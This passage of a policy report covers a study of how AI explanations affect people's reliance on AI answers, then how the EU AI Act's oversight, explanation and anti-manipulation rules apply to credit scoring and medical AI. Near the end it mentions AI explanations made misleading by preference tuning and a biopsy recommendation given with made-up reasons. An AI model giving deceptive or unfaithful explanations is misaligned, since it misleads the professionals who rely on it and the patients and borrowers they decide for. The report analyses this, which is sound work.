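No single form of support is likely to work best everywhere. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared several forms on two kinds of puzzle. In one, people chose the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. In the other, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles of each kind.

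On the visual puzzles, 100 participants worked in five groups of 20. Those without AI got 24.6% right, and those with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding an LLM's explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities for each answer made no significant difference compared with the AI's answer alone. An earlier study with 27 people found that explanations of such puzzles raised confidence but not accuracy.

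On the LSAT questions, explanations helped a great deal. The 80 participants were again in groups of 20:

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With an LLM's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

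The LLM's explanations helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones. One plausible reason is that readers can check a written argument against a short text more easily than they can check a written description of a visual pattern. But the tasks also used different models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a specialised image model for the visual puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT questions. The groups were small, and solving puzzles isn't professional work. A lender should therefore test explanations on its own files before assuming they will work as well there.

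For the visual puzzles, the researchers also calculated the score from using the AI's answer whenever the AI gave it a much higher probability than the alternatives, and the person's answer otherwise. This would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities and made every decision themselves. The researchers calculated this afterwards from existing answers, so it needs a new test. If it holds up, choosing whether the person or the AI decides may sometimes work better than improving the explanation.

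### What the EU AI Act requires

Several provisions of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, are relevant to how AI influences professionals. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, from deployers, who use it in their work. A company that builds a credit-scoring system is a provider, and a bank that buys the system is a deployer.

| Provision | Whom it binds | What it requires |
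|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| Staff who oversee (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Right to explanation (Article 86) | Deployers of certain high-risk systems | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision to affected people who ask |
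| Ban on manipulation (Article 5) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Avoid manipulative or deceptive techniques that meet the Act's test of harm |

The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. It also classifies many medical AI systems as high-risk because product safety law already requires an outside body to assess them.

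The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to explanation is in a different chapter from the other high-risk duties but depends on the same classification, so it is less clear when people can start using it.

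Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable the people overseeing an AI system to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. It emphasizes this awareness for systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions. But a loan officer who knows about automation bias can still follow a wrong recommendation, and the Act sets no limit on how often that may happen. It also doesn't prescribe contrastive explanations, abstention or any other design.

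Providers must also test high-risk systems, partly to ensure that they meet the Act's requirements, including human oversight. A regulator could argue that providers therefore need evidence that oversight works in practice, but the text doesn't require anyone to compare professionals' decisions with and without an explanation.

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system counts as high-risk depends partly on its influence on decisions. A system for a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The provider has to document that assessment but doesn't have to support it with an experiment. Systems that profile individuals can't be exempt, so most credit scoring systems remain high-risk.

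**Explanations for affected people.** A borrower refused a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's output can ask the bank for a "clear and meaningful" explanation if the decision significantly affects him and he considers it harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right belongs to the borrower, so it doesn't entitle the loan officer to an explanation of each recommendation. It also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, which excludes many medical devices.

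The bank may struggle to give an accurate answer if the officer didn't notice the AI's influence on her or saw an unfaithful explanation. The Act requires a meaningful explanation but doesn't set out a test for whether it is faithful.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can fall on another person, so harm to a patient or borrower counts even if the technique was aimed at the professional.

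It seems the ban could cover a scheme like Practice Fusion's paid-for opioid alerts if it used an AI system in Europe. The biopsy recommendation with made-up reasons probably falls outside the ban, because the deception helped the patient. Explanations that become misleading through careless preference tuning are harder to classify, because the Act covers techniques that distort behaviour even if that wasn't the objective, but a manipulative technique must still be purposeful.

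To prove a violation, a regulator would have to show that the professional would otherwise have decided differently. Randomly assigning explanations could provide strong evidence of that across many decisions, though not for any single one. The Act doesn't require providers or deployers to collect such evidence before they show a professional an explanation.
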